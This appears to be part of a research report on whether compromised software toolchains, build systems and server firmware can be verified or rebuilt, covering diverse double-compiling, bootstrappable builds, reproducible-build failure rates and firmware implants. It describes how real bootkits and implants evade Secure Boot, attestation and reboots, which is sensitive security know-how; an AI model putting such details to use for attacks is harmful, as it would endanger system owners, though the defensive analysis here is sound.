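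The dissertation's remedy is to widen the meaning of "compiler" to include everything under suspicion. A could then stand for a whole operating system, with S as the source of all its parts. T would be a separate system with its own compiler, assembler, linker, `strip`, copying tools, libraries and kernel, and would rebuild all of A's tools from source before using them. Anything that can write to the finished files, including the machine, has to differ between the two sides unless people have another reason to trust it.

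This makes the test much more convincing but also much harder to pass, because a single harmless difference in any of these tools can cause a mismatch. Someone also has to read far more source code.

### Building up from 357 bytes

A bootstrappable build does not need a second large system. People start with a seed small enough to check by hand and build each tool from source with the tools they have already made.

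Guix, a package manager and version of Linux, has taken this furthest. According to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), it once depended on about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs that nobody could realistically audit. Anyone could reproduce these programs exactly, but only with an earlier version of Guix. Guix later reduced them to about 60 megabytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* then announced that more than 22,000 packages and build steps could all be traced back to a 357-byte program.

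That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes each pair to a file as one byte. Its own source is a list of its digits with comments, so a reader can check the program against the source byte by byte, which is why Guix treats the program as source code. The program is 714 digits long, short enough to print on a page and type in again.

Each later tool lets people write the next in a more convenient language:

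| Tool | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into a program |
| hex1, M0, hex2, M1 | Labels and named instructions, in small steps |
| M2-Planet | A compiler for a simple form of C |
| GNU Mes | An interpreter for the language Scheme, which runs a fuller C compiler |
| TinyCC (tcc) | A more capable C compiler |
| An old GCC, then a modern one | The compiler that builds the rest of the system |

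The tools before Mes belong to a project called stage0. Other languages need their own chains. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes Camlboot, which builds the OCaml compiler without a ready-made one.

This approach would defeat an attack like the one on `strip`, because people would build `strip` from source without ever running a ready-made copy. Wheeler notes that a bootstrappable build protects only people who use its results, but that the compiler it produces is an excellent choice for T, the trusted compiler in diverse double-compiling. If a surviving copy of GCC passes a test against that compiler, people can go on using the copy.

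### What the small seed leaves on trust

The 357 bytes cover only the seed. To run hex0, Guix needs a working Linux kernel, which is many thousands of times larger. It also needs programs to start each step and pass files along. Guix has replaced the usual command shell and its utilities with versions written in Scheme, but these need an interpreter. A compromised kernel or interpreter could alter any file in the chain.

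The live-bootstrap project also tries to remove the kernel from this list. By default it starts the computer from a tiny program written in hexadecimal, which builds a simple kernel. That kernel runs the early tools up to tcc, which builds a larger kernel called Fiwix, and Fiwix runs the build until Linux can take over. But someone still has to use an ordinary computer to put the source code on a disk. The project's documentation from April 2024 describes this need for outside preparation as an unsolved problem. A subverted computer could alter the source at this point, and the change could go unnoticed unless people checked the source afterwards on a different system.

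Users of both projects must still trust the firmware and the chips. Gaigalas (2026) writes in *Bootstrapping Is Not Security Paranoia* that a pure bootstrap would also require firmware and microcode (the code inside a processor) of known origin, and hardware whose behaviour people could fully verify. Gaigalas thinks nobody will reach this ideal, and values small seeds because they leave fewer assumptions to check.

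The source code is harder to check than the seed, because the chain eventually includes GCC and Linux, which are far too big for a small team to read in an emergency. The team would instead have to compare the source with hashes recorded before the attack.

A team would also need time. A developer remarks in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2023) that Mes can easily run for ten minutes on an ordinary PC processor. A full live-bootstrap run takes much longer, since its documentation lists about 180 steps, several of which build large compilers. Unexpected dependencies could add more time. Gaigalas reports that live-bootstrap's developers kept finding tools that supposedly needed only a C compiler but also depended on a particular shell or file layout. A rehearsal on the machines people expect to use would give a better estimate than any published figure.

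Small seeds are usable in 2026 but not yet standard. NixOS, for example, still starts from the much larger seed that Malka and colleagues attacked. The complete live-bootstrap chain is practical only on x86, the processor family used in most PCs, although developers are working on support for others. Wheeler lists a newer project by Laurent Huberdeau, from January 2026, that builds a C toolchain from the standard Unix command shell. A second chain with a different root would let people check whether both led to the same compiler.

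### When a toolchain counts as lost

Wheeler and the bootstrapping projects set out to make toolchains trustworthy and did not define when one is beyond recovery. Their work does imply a test. A toolchain should count as lost only if both of these hold within the time that people can afford:

- No two independent toolchains give matching results in diverse double-compiling.
- Nobody can take an auditable seed all the way to a working compiler on any machine that people are prepared to accept.

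Both conditions must hold because success with either method provides a toolchain. One infected compiler or a single mismatch is not enough. Even a mismatch in every pair does not meet both conditions if the seed still works.

Honest compilers often fail to match at first, so the first condition means little without earlier results. Planners should run the test on each pair beforehand and record the exact versions, settings and hashes. If a pair matched in rehearsal and a second team confirms that it no longer does, something has changed, but planners can learn almost nothing about the attack from a new failure in a pair that never matched. They should also write down why they consider each pair independent, including who or what wrote the compilers, what built them, and which other tools and machines they share.

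Two compilers can also produce matching results because both are infected, so comparing them could miss a backdoor. The most convincing pair would be one compiler built from an audited starting program and another with a separate history, each running on a different kind of machine.

For the second condition, the record should include the reason each attempt failed. If the source was missing, authentic copies from the archive might be enough. If nobody could find an acceptable machine, people would need the archived hardware as well.

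## What does a failed reproducible build show?

A team with a working compiler still needs thousands of other programs, and it has to find out whether surviving machines build them faithfully. One way to check is to use reproducible builds, which give the same output, bit for bit, whenever someone builds the same source in the same specified environment. Anyone can repeat such a build and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published program. If the hashes differ, an attacker may have altered one of the two files, but a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack because clean programs also fail this comparison, in some collections most of the time.

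### Getting the same file twice

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. In C, the compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date, so source code that includes it produces a different file on a different day. Similarly, `__FILE__` can insert the name of the build folder. *They don't care about this* (2026) also lists the order in which a disk returns its files, the times and owners recorded in archive files, and leftover data in memory, which caused one of the mismatches in Wheeler's trial with tcc. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, adds builds that run several tasks at once and let the order in which they finish affect the output.

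Developers remove these causes one at a time. They give every tool the same fixed date, sort the files, and build in a folder with a fixed name. They also pin the environment by recording the exact version of every tool and library, so that other people can install the same ones. The program strip-nondeterminism removes some of the remaining variation from finished files, and diffoscope shows where two files differ. *Kettle* (2026) points out that a single varying component breaks the guarantee for the whole chain.

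Repeatable builds protect users only if somebody repeats them. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that there are very few rebuilders, independent parties that repeat a build to check a published program. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian Linux, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Levsen, who works on Debian's main service, urged others to set up more so that users would not have to trust him alone.

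Some newer tools use several rebuilders. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project started by Debian members, describes a demonstration in which a computer installs a package only if enough rebuilders have confirmed it. The demonstration uses two rebuilders. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system for Nix, the package collection behind NixOS. Each participant's computer signs the hashes of what it builds and sends them to a central server for comparison. An early version had collected more than 150,000 reports.

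### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian now requires most new software to be reproducible. Since 9 May 2026, it has kept new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes its next release, if its rebuilding service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates to packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. Paul Gevers announced the rule on the release team's behalf in Debian's *bits from the release team*.

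The rule has exceptions. According to Levsen, packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and the release team can let a blocked package through on request. The team can also ignore results for some types of processor, and it currently exempts the small packages that the Debian installer uses. In a follow-up message, Gevers told developers who want an exception to explain why they cannot fix the problem.

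Debian packages go through two tests. The one behind the rule tries to recreate the original build from a record that Debian saved at the time, and compares the result with the file Debian distributes. On the day the rule took effect, 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary PC processors matched, as did 98.3% of those that run on any processor. Rates for the other processors Levsen lists ranged from 91.1% to 97.7%.

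The second is a stress test, which looks for conditions that could make a build vary. A live page from Reproducible Builds shows that 95.4% of about 38,000 packages passed on PC processors, 3.3% produced a different file, and 0.9% did not build.

The ban on regressions may be the most useful part of the rule for anyone planning for a disaster, because it gives Debian a reason to track which packages match and to investigate when one stops matching.

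### How often builds fail without an attack

Other collections do much worse than Debian, and builds that once matched can stop matching as they age. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, checks whether it can reproduce the apps it publishes. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check between 2018 and 2026. F-Droid had not recorded the exact environment for each build, so they recreated four generations of its build system and chose among them by each app's publication date.

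They managed to build 15,831 of the app versions, and 94% of those still matched. Counting the failed builds, about 21% of the original set no longer reproduced. Missing dependencies, the outside code that a build downloads, caused about 76% of the build failures, and missing source code another 10%. In a sample of the mismatches, some builds had used a different version of a library and others a different Java compiler.

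PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has far lower rates. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, on 10,449 releases of popular packages. The tools first had to identify the version of the source each release came from, and they sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, Macaron built version 1.5.1 of a package called freezegun instead of version 1.5.2, because it used the source from just before the developers changed the version number. Most of the variation was in files that describe a package, for example by naming the tool that built it.

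Nix has much better results. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, analysed more than 709,000 builds of packages from 2017 to 2023 and found that embedded dates caused about 15% of the mismatches. Reproducible Builds summarises a later report by the same researchers, in which up to 93% of packages matched for 2024. Docker images, which bundle a program with most of what it needs to run, have far worse results. Reproducible Builds describes a study by Oreofe Solarin in which hardly any matched before Solarin changed the build settings, and most still did not match afterwards.

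| Collection | Attempted | Built successfully | Identical, among those built |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Droid apps that had once matched | 18,904 | 83.7% | 94% |
| PyPI, with Macaron | 10,449 | 68.0% | 15.4% |
| PyPI, with OSS Rebuild | 10,449 | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Docker images, before changes to settings | 2,000 projects | 56% | 2.7% |
| Nix, 2017–2023 | over 709,000 | over 99% | 69% to 91% |
| Debian's next release, stress test | about 38,000 | 98.7% | 96.7% |

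No known attack explains any of these failures. The rates seem to depend mainly on how carefully people recorded and preserved what went into each build. A Nix package comes with an exact description of its build environment, while many Android builds download code from websites whose operators never promised to keep it available.

Nix rebuilds might fail more often in a disaster than these results suggest. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), by the same three researchers, cautions that their rebuilds relied on a central store of ready-made files. Without it, more would probably fail, especially where the original source had disappeared from the internet. If an attack took that store and the public code sites offline, many builds would fail even on clean machines.

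### What one mismatch is worth

Suppose an attacker has tampered with 1 package in 10,000, and tampering always causes a mismatch. Suppose also that 6% of clean packages mismatch, roughly the rate among the F-Droid apps that still built. Out of a million packages, all 100 that the attacker altered will mismatch, but so will 59,994 clean ones. The chance that any one mismatch comes from tampering is 100 in 60,094, or about 1 in 600.

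In general, if *p* is the share of packages with tampering and *f* is the share of clean packages that mismatch, then

chance of tampering after a mismatch = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Reducing *f* makes each mismatch more informative. If *f* is 2.8%, the share of PC packages that failed Debian's main test, the chance in this example rises to about 1 in 280. If *f* is 81%, the share of OSS Rebuild's PyPI results that differed, the chance is about 1 in 8,100, hardly more than before the test. These figures assume that nearly all existing mismatches are harmless, which nobody has checked. Levsen lists common causes, from timestamps to "all the rest", and remarks that there might be backdoors among them.

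The answer also depends heavily on *p*. If an attack had altered 1 package in 10, the same mismatch would mean a 65% chance of tampering. People would be least sure of *p* when they needed it, so two teams could reasonably disagree about what the same mismatch meant.

Dietrich and colleagues call a simple mismatch on PyPI a weak signal for this reason, and they warn that engineers who get mostly false alarms start to ignore them all. They propose using a program that disregards differences that cannot affect what a package does, such as the location of its licence file. Among rebuilds that clearly started from the right source, the program classed 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published file. This reduces false alarms, but people have to trust the program's rules, which the team checked by reading them and did not formally prove.

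### Stronger evidence

Planners can rule out most harmless causes of a mismatch by fixing the inputs in advance. They can store everything needed to build a set of packages, including the toolchain, and keep only the packages that match in every rehearsal. The stored inputs can't vanish from a website or change version. If dozens of these packages stopped matching after an attack, ordinary decay could not be the reason.

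When build inputs aren't fixed, even thousands of sudden failures may have a harmless cause. In 2021 F-Droid appears to have retested its whole collection, and apps from before 2018, which had often matched, stopped matching entirely. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the testing tools partly caused this.

Debian had a similar scare in the same week as its new rule. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report, gave a reproducibility rate of only 75.7% for the testing collection on PC processors, because 21% of packages did not compile. On ARM processors the rate was 94.5%. Packages for the two kinds of processor are built from nearly all the same source code, so the fault was probably in the tools or machines that did the PC builds. The report mentions no attack, and the PC rate on the project's live page is now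 back above 95%.

Both cases show why mismatches should not be counted as independent evidence. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attacker has infected a toolchain in a way that makes every build mismatch. If clean packages failed independently 6% of the time, three mismatches in a row would raise that chance to about 1 in 3. But a wrong clock or a bad update can make thousands of packages fail together. A hundred mismatches from one machine may therefore be little stronger evidence than one, until somebody repeats the builds on a separate machine.

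The content of the mismatches can be more informative than their number. Unrelated programs would rarely gain the same new piece of code. In the NixOS study, for example, comparing clean builds with those made using the altered `strip` would have shown the same added code repeatedly. A harmless change of compiler can also leave a pattern like this, as the Java compilers did in some F-Droid apps, but rebuilding with the original compiler version removes the difference. Code is much stronger evidence of an implant if it remains after a rebuild with the original version and unchanged inputs, and nobody can trace it to the source or to a documented feature of a tool.

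Investigators should keep the complete files from both builds, because a summary of the differences may leave out the cause. Gevers mentions packages for which Debian's comparison shows only a changed identification number. The real difference is probably visible only in separate debugging files, which the test does not compare.

An unexplained difference can also reveal an accidental fault. In August 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that a package had stopped building reproducibly, which exposed a problem with the policies of AppArmor, a Linux security feature.

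### When rebuilders agree on a poisoned program

It is also a mistake to trust a match too much, because matching files show only that a build is consistent. The tools that produced them may still be malicious. Malka and colleagues note that rebuilders that start from the same infected seed will all reproduce the same implant, bit for bit.

Rebuilders need the same tools to get the same file, so pinning the build environment makes them more likely to copy anything hidden in it. Debian's rebuilders, for example, recreate the original environment from packages that Debian distributed, so they still rely on Debian's compiler even though they don't rely on its build machines.

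Suppose five rebuilders each have a 5% chance of being compromised. If their risks are independent, the chance that an attacker has compromised all five is about 3 in 10 million. If the only risk is a seed that they all share, the chance is still 5%, however many rebuilders take part. Requiring several rebuilders to agree therefore adds protection only to the extent that their risks are independent.

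Agreement between builds does rule out some attacks. For example, someone who rebuilt Orion from clean source on a separate server would have got a different file from the one SolarWinds distributed. The rebuilder must be independent of the original builder. Nanni and colleagues point out that F-Droid runs its own verification server, and that the checks would give strong extra assurance only if someone else ran it.

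Rebuilders can start from different seeds and still get identical files. If one starts from an existing compiler and another from hex0, and both build the same version of the same compiler, the results should match, as in diverse double-compiling. Everything then built with those compilers should match too. A match is stronger evidence if the two sides share no other build tools.

### An indicator that allows for both mistakes

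Dietrich and colleagues assume that when a rebuild differs from the published file, the published file is more likely to be at fault, because the rebuild took place in a secure environment. After a widespread compromise, the reverse may be true, because the published file may date from before the attack while the machine repeating the build may be compromised. If someone recorded the file's hash before the attack, a mismatch points to a problem with today's machines, tools or inputs.

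None of these studies proposes an indicator for deciding whether surviving systems can still rebuild trustworthy computing, but their results suggest one:

> Rebuilt packages on a fixed list no longer match the hashes recorded before the attack, although every input is unchanged. The failure occurs with two toolchains from different seeds, on separate machines. Both toolchains produced the recorded hashes in rehearsal. A second team gets the same result, and nobody can find an ordinary cause.

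The fixed list and unchanged inputs guard against false alarms, and the different seeds and older hashes guard against false agreement. Each possible result has a different meaning:

| Result | Likely meaning | What it implies for rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Both toolchains match the recorded hash | Both built this package correctly | Two recovery paths still work for this package |
| Only one matches | The other toolchain or its machine has a fault or an implant | One recovery path still works |
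| Neither matches, but they match each other | Both share a cause, such as an altered input, a wrong setting or the same implant | Unclear until people replace what the two sides share |
| Neither matches, and they differ from each other | Each side has its own fault, or something is interfering with both | Neither path works as tested |
| The build does not finish | An input is missing or a machine is faulty | Says nothing yet about tampering |

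A match covers only the package tested, so the tests should include the programs people would need first, such as a compiler, a kernel and tools for copying and hashing files.

People must also be able to run the test without opening the recovery archive. A typical hash is 64 characters long, so planners can print the list and keep copies in several places. The inputs are much larger, and if the only complete set is inside the archive, people would have to open it to find out whether they needed to. Planners should therefore keep a second set outside the archive and check it against the printed hashes before each test.

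## How would anyone know that a whole fleet's firmware is compromised?

A clean compiler and clean source code can still produce a bad program if firmware on the build machine interferes. One infected computer is a small loss because people can use another. An infected fleet can make rebuilding impossible only if nobody can find a clean machine in it, and testing a sample of machines can rarely show that none are clean.

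### Where firmware is stored

The main firmware of a PC or server sets up the hardware and loads the operating system. It is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, which keeps its contents without power. Most of this firmware now follows a standard called UEFI. *Decoding UEFI Firmware* (Wei, Keown and Zimmer, 2023) explains that UEFI has largely replaced the older BIOS on x86 machines and is also common on Arm servers.

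Most servers also contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to control the server remotely. In *Lights Out*, HD Moore (2026) notes that a BMC has its own processor, memory, flash chip and copy of Linux. It starts before the server does and keeps running when the server is off. Drives, network cards and graphics processors have their own firmware too.

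Reinstalling the operating system changes none of this firmware because it writes only to the disk, and replacing the disk leaves the motherboard's firmware unchanged. Even a firmware update can fail to remove an implant, because the old firmware may control the installation of the new version. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, an implant in the BMCs of HPE servers that faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place.

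Malicious code can also spread between the parts of a server. According to Moore, software with full control of the operating system can rewrite the BMC's firmware on some servers without a password. A BMC can in turn supply programs that the server runs at start-up. On one HPE model, the BMC can also read and write part of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. Researchers used this access in 2019 to recover NotPetya's encryption keys from a locked server.

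### Implants in the chip and bootkits on the disk

A firmware implant is stored in a flash chip. In 2018, the security company ESET found LoJax, the first UEFI implant known to have been used in a real attack. Kaspersky reported another, MoonBounce, in 2022.

A bootkit also runs before the operating system, but its files are on the disk, in a small partition that holds the start-up programs. Help Net Security's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit disables Windows security mechanisms* (2023) describes one that criminals sold for $5,000. BlackLotus gets past Secure Boot, a feature that makes the firmware check the signature on each start-up program. It brings its own copy of an old Microsoft program that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2022, but computers still accepted the old copies.

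Kaspersky disclosed a similar bootkit, BlackX, in October 2026. Spies had used it early that year against diplomatic agencies in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop* reports that every victim had a fully updated copy of Windows. The victims' administrators had not taken the separate manual step that blocks the old Microsoft programs. If a user tries to open the bootkit's files, its driver starts the Windows Calculator instead, so people need to examine the disk from another computer.

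Where the malware is stored matters a great deal for rebuilding. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* explains that BlackX can survive a reinstallation if the boot partition stays unchanged. Erasing the whole disk would remove it. New or fully erased disks could therefore make a million computers usable again if they had only a bootkit, but not if they had implants like MoonBounce in the flash chip. A bootkit runs early enough that it might also install such an implant, so finding a bootkit is a reason to check the flash chip.

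### One flaw in many makers' machines

Computers from different makers often share much of their firmware. Three of the main firmware suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, build on an open-source project called EDK II, as does Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, noted in 2024 that many companies use EDK II code unchanged and pass it on to others.

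In October 2026 the project disclosed a flaw in this code, CVE-2026-97631, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. It affects servers that load their operating system over a network. During this process the firmware accepts error messages from the network and copies each into a 504-byte space. According to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), the code checks the length incorrectly, so a longer message overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can use the extra bytes to run code with the processor's highest privileges before the operating system starts.

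AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found the flaw, which dates from April 2008. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), Google's Gemini-based review system flagged it in May, and the company's engineers then exploited the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot switched on. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in September from the source code alone. Several teams had run automated tests on the same network code after an earlier set of flaws, PixieFail, but evidently missed this one, according to TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II*.

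An attacker would find it hard to use the flaw against a whole fleet:

- The target must be starting up over a network when the attacker's message arrives. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* notes that machines starting from internal drives are not at risk.
- The attacker has to know the exact firmware. Jesse Michael of the security company Eclypsium told reporters that an attack needs adapting to each model, version and configuration. Without that knowledge, the attacker can probably only crash the machine.
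- The malicious code runs once and disappears at the next restart, unless it installs something more lasting.
- Some products are unaffected. Intel said it knew of no affected products among those it still supports, and Arm said the flaw does not apply to its products.

Nobody had reported a real attack by 2 December 2026, although attack code was reportedly public. The number of affected servers is unknown. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use, because each maker must build it into its own firmware.

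An attack that requires network start-up would threaten a recovery team more than an ordinary office. Administrators use network start-up to reinstall many servers at once, which a recovery team would want to do after a disaster. If the adversary still controlled a machine on the same network, it could attack each server as the team tried to clean it. An AI that can find such a flaw from source code might also be able to adapt the attack to many models of computer, though nobody has reported one doing so.

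A team may also struggle to learn which makers a flaw affects. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) describes a different way around Secure Boot, using a diagnostic program that some makers leave in the flash chip. CERT/CC contacted most of the 22 companies on its list in April. When it published the flaw in September, it listed four as affected, two as unaffected and sixteen as "unknown". One of the affected companies, GIGABYTE, traced its problem to code from another, AMI, so buying a GIGABYTE board instead of one with AMI's name on it would not have avoided the flaw.

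### What the BMC survey measured

Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in August 2026 and estimated how many devices they expose. BMCs made up about two thirds of the exposed devices on the public internet and nearly all of those on companies' internal networks.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
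| Open to an easy attack without a password, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, with Moore's new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The real difference between the two networks may be small. More than a fifth of the public devices were decoys that researchers and companies had set up to attract attackers. Moore's scanner counted the decoys in the total without testing them. Excluding them would raise the public figure to about 29%. The internal devices came from runZero's customers, who may not be typical.

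News reports give other figures because Moore gave a second talk with the same title that month, using a different definition that included default and weak passwords. By that definition, the shares were 21% on the internet and 30% on internal networks.

These percentages measure how many devices were vulnerable, not how many were infected. The scan tested whether an attacker could get in and did not look for implants. An infected device could pass the scan if, for example, an intruder installed an implant and then fixed the flaw to keep other attackers out.

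The survey is better evidence of how widely an attacker could spread. Moore's team used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, and confirmed 123 flaws after about a month of intensive work. Some are in OpenBMC, an open-source project used by Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and Google, according to Network World. An adversary could run a similar search and keep the results secret.

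### Checks that the machine makes on itself

The easiest check is to query a device for its firmware version. An implant can return the expected version, so this check is reliable only if the device isn't compromised. Copying the flash chip's contents through the operating system has a similar weakness, as Paulina explains in *Running Malware Below the OS*.

Secure Boot also depends on the firmware, which checks the signatures, so an implant there can skip the check. Even uncompromised firmware will accept a dangerous program if its signature is valid. ESET found eleven old Linux start-up programs, called shims, that Microsoft had signed and that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft blocked them in June 2026, but according to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026), the number still in circulation is unknown.

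Measured boot keeps a record of what ran and does not block anything. Each stage of the start-up computes a hash of the next and sends it to a security chip called a TPM. The chip combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ∥ hash of the next stage)

Here H is a hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. If anyone changes a stage or the order in which stages run, the final value changes. Software that runs later can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value without a restart.

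Attestation lets another computer check this record. That computer sends the TPM a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the number and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The other computer then compares the values with those expected from clean firmware.

On many machines, however, code in the main flash chip makes the first measurement. An implant that controls this code can send the TPM the hash of clean firmware, and the TPM will then put a genuine signature on a false record. The AEGIS design has the same weak point at level 0. Some processors verify the first piece of firmware themselves, which makes this attack harder.

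Attestation can also miss code that arrives after the measurement. An attacker who exploits the EDK II flaw leaves the maker's firmware unchanged, so its hash is correct, and then sends in code through a network message that nothing measures. Infobae reports that such attacks can defeat attestation. Attestation records also often leave out the BMC, the drives and the network card.

A device can also give a false report by accident. The Hacker News' *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* (2025) describes motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI whose firmware indicated that a memory protection was active during start-up when the firmware had never switched it on.

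### Reading the chip from outside

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by reading the flash chip with an external programmer. This small device clips onto the chip's pins, or holds the chip after someone removes it from the board, and copies its contents while the computer is off. None of the computer's software runs, so an implant in the firmware cannot alter the copy to conceal itself. The investigator then compares the copy with a reference from before the compromise.

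A flash chip stores settings, serial numbers and logs as well as firmware, so its complete contents differ even between clean machines of the same model. The reference used for comparison has to cover the parts that should be identical. Someone still has to account for the rest, because attackers can also use altered settings. Moore found that attackers could make lasting changes to several generations of one maker's BMC by restoring an altered settings file, without replacing any firmware.

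Without a known-good reference, an investigator has to work out what the code does, which may be impossible. For some older Huawei BMCs, Moore found no way to decrypt the firmware files without a key held in a chip on the board.

A server also stores firmware in many places. Reading the main chip will not reveal an implant in the BMC or a drive, and a clip cannot reach the firmware of some small controllers because it is stored in the same package as the processor. The chip programmer and the computer that receives the copy could also be compromised. Reading the chip twice, with equipment from different makers, would reduce that risk.

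| Method | Reliance on the suspect machine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the firmware version | Complete | Any implant that gives the expected answer |
| Secure Boot | The firmware makes the check | Implants in the firmware, and flawed programs with valid signatures |
| Measured boot and attestation | The first code to run, and the TPM | False first measurements, code that arrives later, and parts that nobody measures |
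| External reading | The flash chip itself | Implants in other chips, and anything missing from the reference |

External reading is the most convincing of these methods but the slowest, because someone has to open every machine. For a large fleet, people would have to rely on a sample.

### What 300 machines can show

Suppose a team picks *n* machines at random from a large fleet in which a share *p* has implants, and suppose its test makes no mistakes. Then

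chance that every machine in the sample is clean = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the fleet is infected, the chance of picking 300 clean machines in a row is about 5%. A team that finds 300 clean machines can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of the fleet is infected.

The same calculation applies if all 300 are infected. The team can then say, with the same confidence, that less than 1% of the fleet is clean. In a fleet of a million, that still allows for almost 10,000 clean machines, and a recovery team might need only a few. Ruling out smaller numbers takes far more work:

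| Clean machines the team wants to rule out, in a fleet of a million | Machines to test, all of them infected |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | About 300 |
| 1,000 or more | About 3,000 |
| 100 or more | About 29,500 |
| 10 or more | About 259,000 |
| Even one | 950,000 |

Sampling is a good way to show that most of a fleet is clean, but it is poorly suited to showing that every machine is compromised.

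An imperfect test weakens both conclusions. If the test detects one implant in ten, 300 passes show only that less than about 10% of the fleet is infected. If an out-of-date reference makes half of all clean machines fail, up to 2% of the fleet could still be clean after 300 failures. A test that gives every machine the same result, whether or not it is infected, provides no information.

Random samples also tend to miss unusual machines, which may be the most likely to have escaped compromise. If 1,000 machines in a fleet of a million belong to a rare type, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. At Maersk, a random check of 10 of the roughly 150 domain controllers would have missed the one that survived, in Ghana, about 93% of the time.

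If the first machines sampled are compromised, people would do better to search for machines that the attack is less likely to have affected. These might include computers stored since before the attack, models with unrelated firmware, and equipment that nobody ever connected to a network.

### When nobody can pick out a clean machine

Whether rebuilding is possible depends more on having a working test for implants than on the share of machines infected. If 99% of a fleet has implants but external reading still works, a team will find a clean machine after about 100 readings on average. If no test works, nobody can identify the clean machines, even if they make up half the fleet and number half a million. Nobody can estimate the infected share without a working test either.

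The more useful indicator is therefore the loss of every means of telling clean machines from infected ones, across makers whose firmware is independent. Firmware researchers have not proposed this indicator. It follows from the limits of their methods and from the arithmetic of sampling. For a particular type of machine, any of these findings would be evidence that the means had gone:

- A machine passes an external reading, but investigators then confirm by another route, such as its network traffic, that it has an implant.
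- Different programmers repeatedly copy different contents from the same chip. A loose clip can cause this as well, so the team should first repeat the readings with the chip off the board.
- Nobody can find a reference for that model from before the compromise, or an untouched machine from which to make one.

A missing reference is the easiest of these to prevent. Planners can add firmware hashes for a few common models to their printed list of package hashes. They can also rehearse each method on machines they have deliberately altered, as they would for build tools. If a method already failed in rehearsal, they cannot later count it as lost.

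Planners should count independent makers by the origin of their code rather than by brand. Three brands that use AMI firmware provide little more than one recovery path, and AMI, Insyde and Phoenix are only partly independent because all three use EDK II. Servers from different makers may also run the same BMC software. A better set of recovery machines would include different processors and unrelated firmware, with some machines simple enough that people can read the contents of every chip that stores code.

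If at least one type on the list still has a working test, and a machine of that type passes it, people can rebuild from that machine. They may also be able to clean or replace others. If no type meets both conditions, some surviving computers may still be clean, but nobody has grounds for trusting any particular one.

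## Can a suspect machine be made trustworthy again?

A recovery team that cannot find a clean machine can still try to clean an infected one. The remedies, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are cutting the power, reinstalling the software, rewriting the firmware chips with outside equipment, replacing parts, and replacing the whole machine. The cheapest remedy that works depends on where the malicious code is, which the team may not know. A machine is beyond recovery only if it still fails an outside check after the team has tried every remedy it can afford.

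### An implant that a power cut removes

In April 2026 the US and British cybersecurity agencies published an analysis of Firestarter, an implant in Cisco firewalls. CISA (2026), the US agency, warned that the implant could survive firmware patches and reboots. A state-sponsored spying group had got in through flaws that Cisco fixed in September 2025, but the fix did not remove existing implants. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group infected one federal device before 25 September 2025 and was still able to return to it in March 2026.

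Cisco's research group, Talos, worked out how Firestarter survives a restart. The malicious code runs in the firewall's memory. When an administrator restarts the firewall, the operating system first signals its programs to stop. Firestarter then saves a copy of itself under the name of a log file and changes a list of start-up commands so that the copy will run. After the restart, it loads itself into memory, restores the original list and deletes the program file it started from. Pulling out the power cord sends no stop signal, so Firestarter cannot save a copy of itself.

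Cisco (2026) confirmed that unplugging the device removes the implant but did not recommend it, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. It strongly advised owners to reimage the device instead, which means erasing its software and installing a fresh copy.

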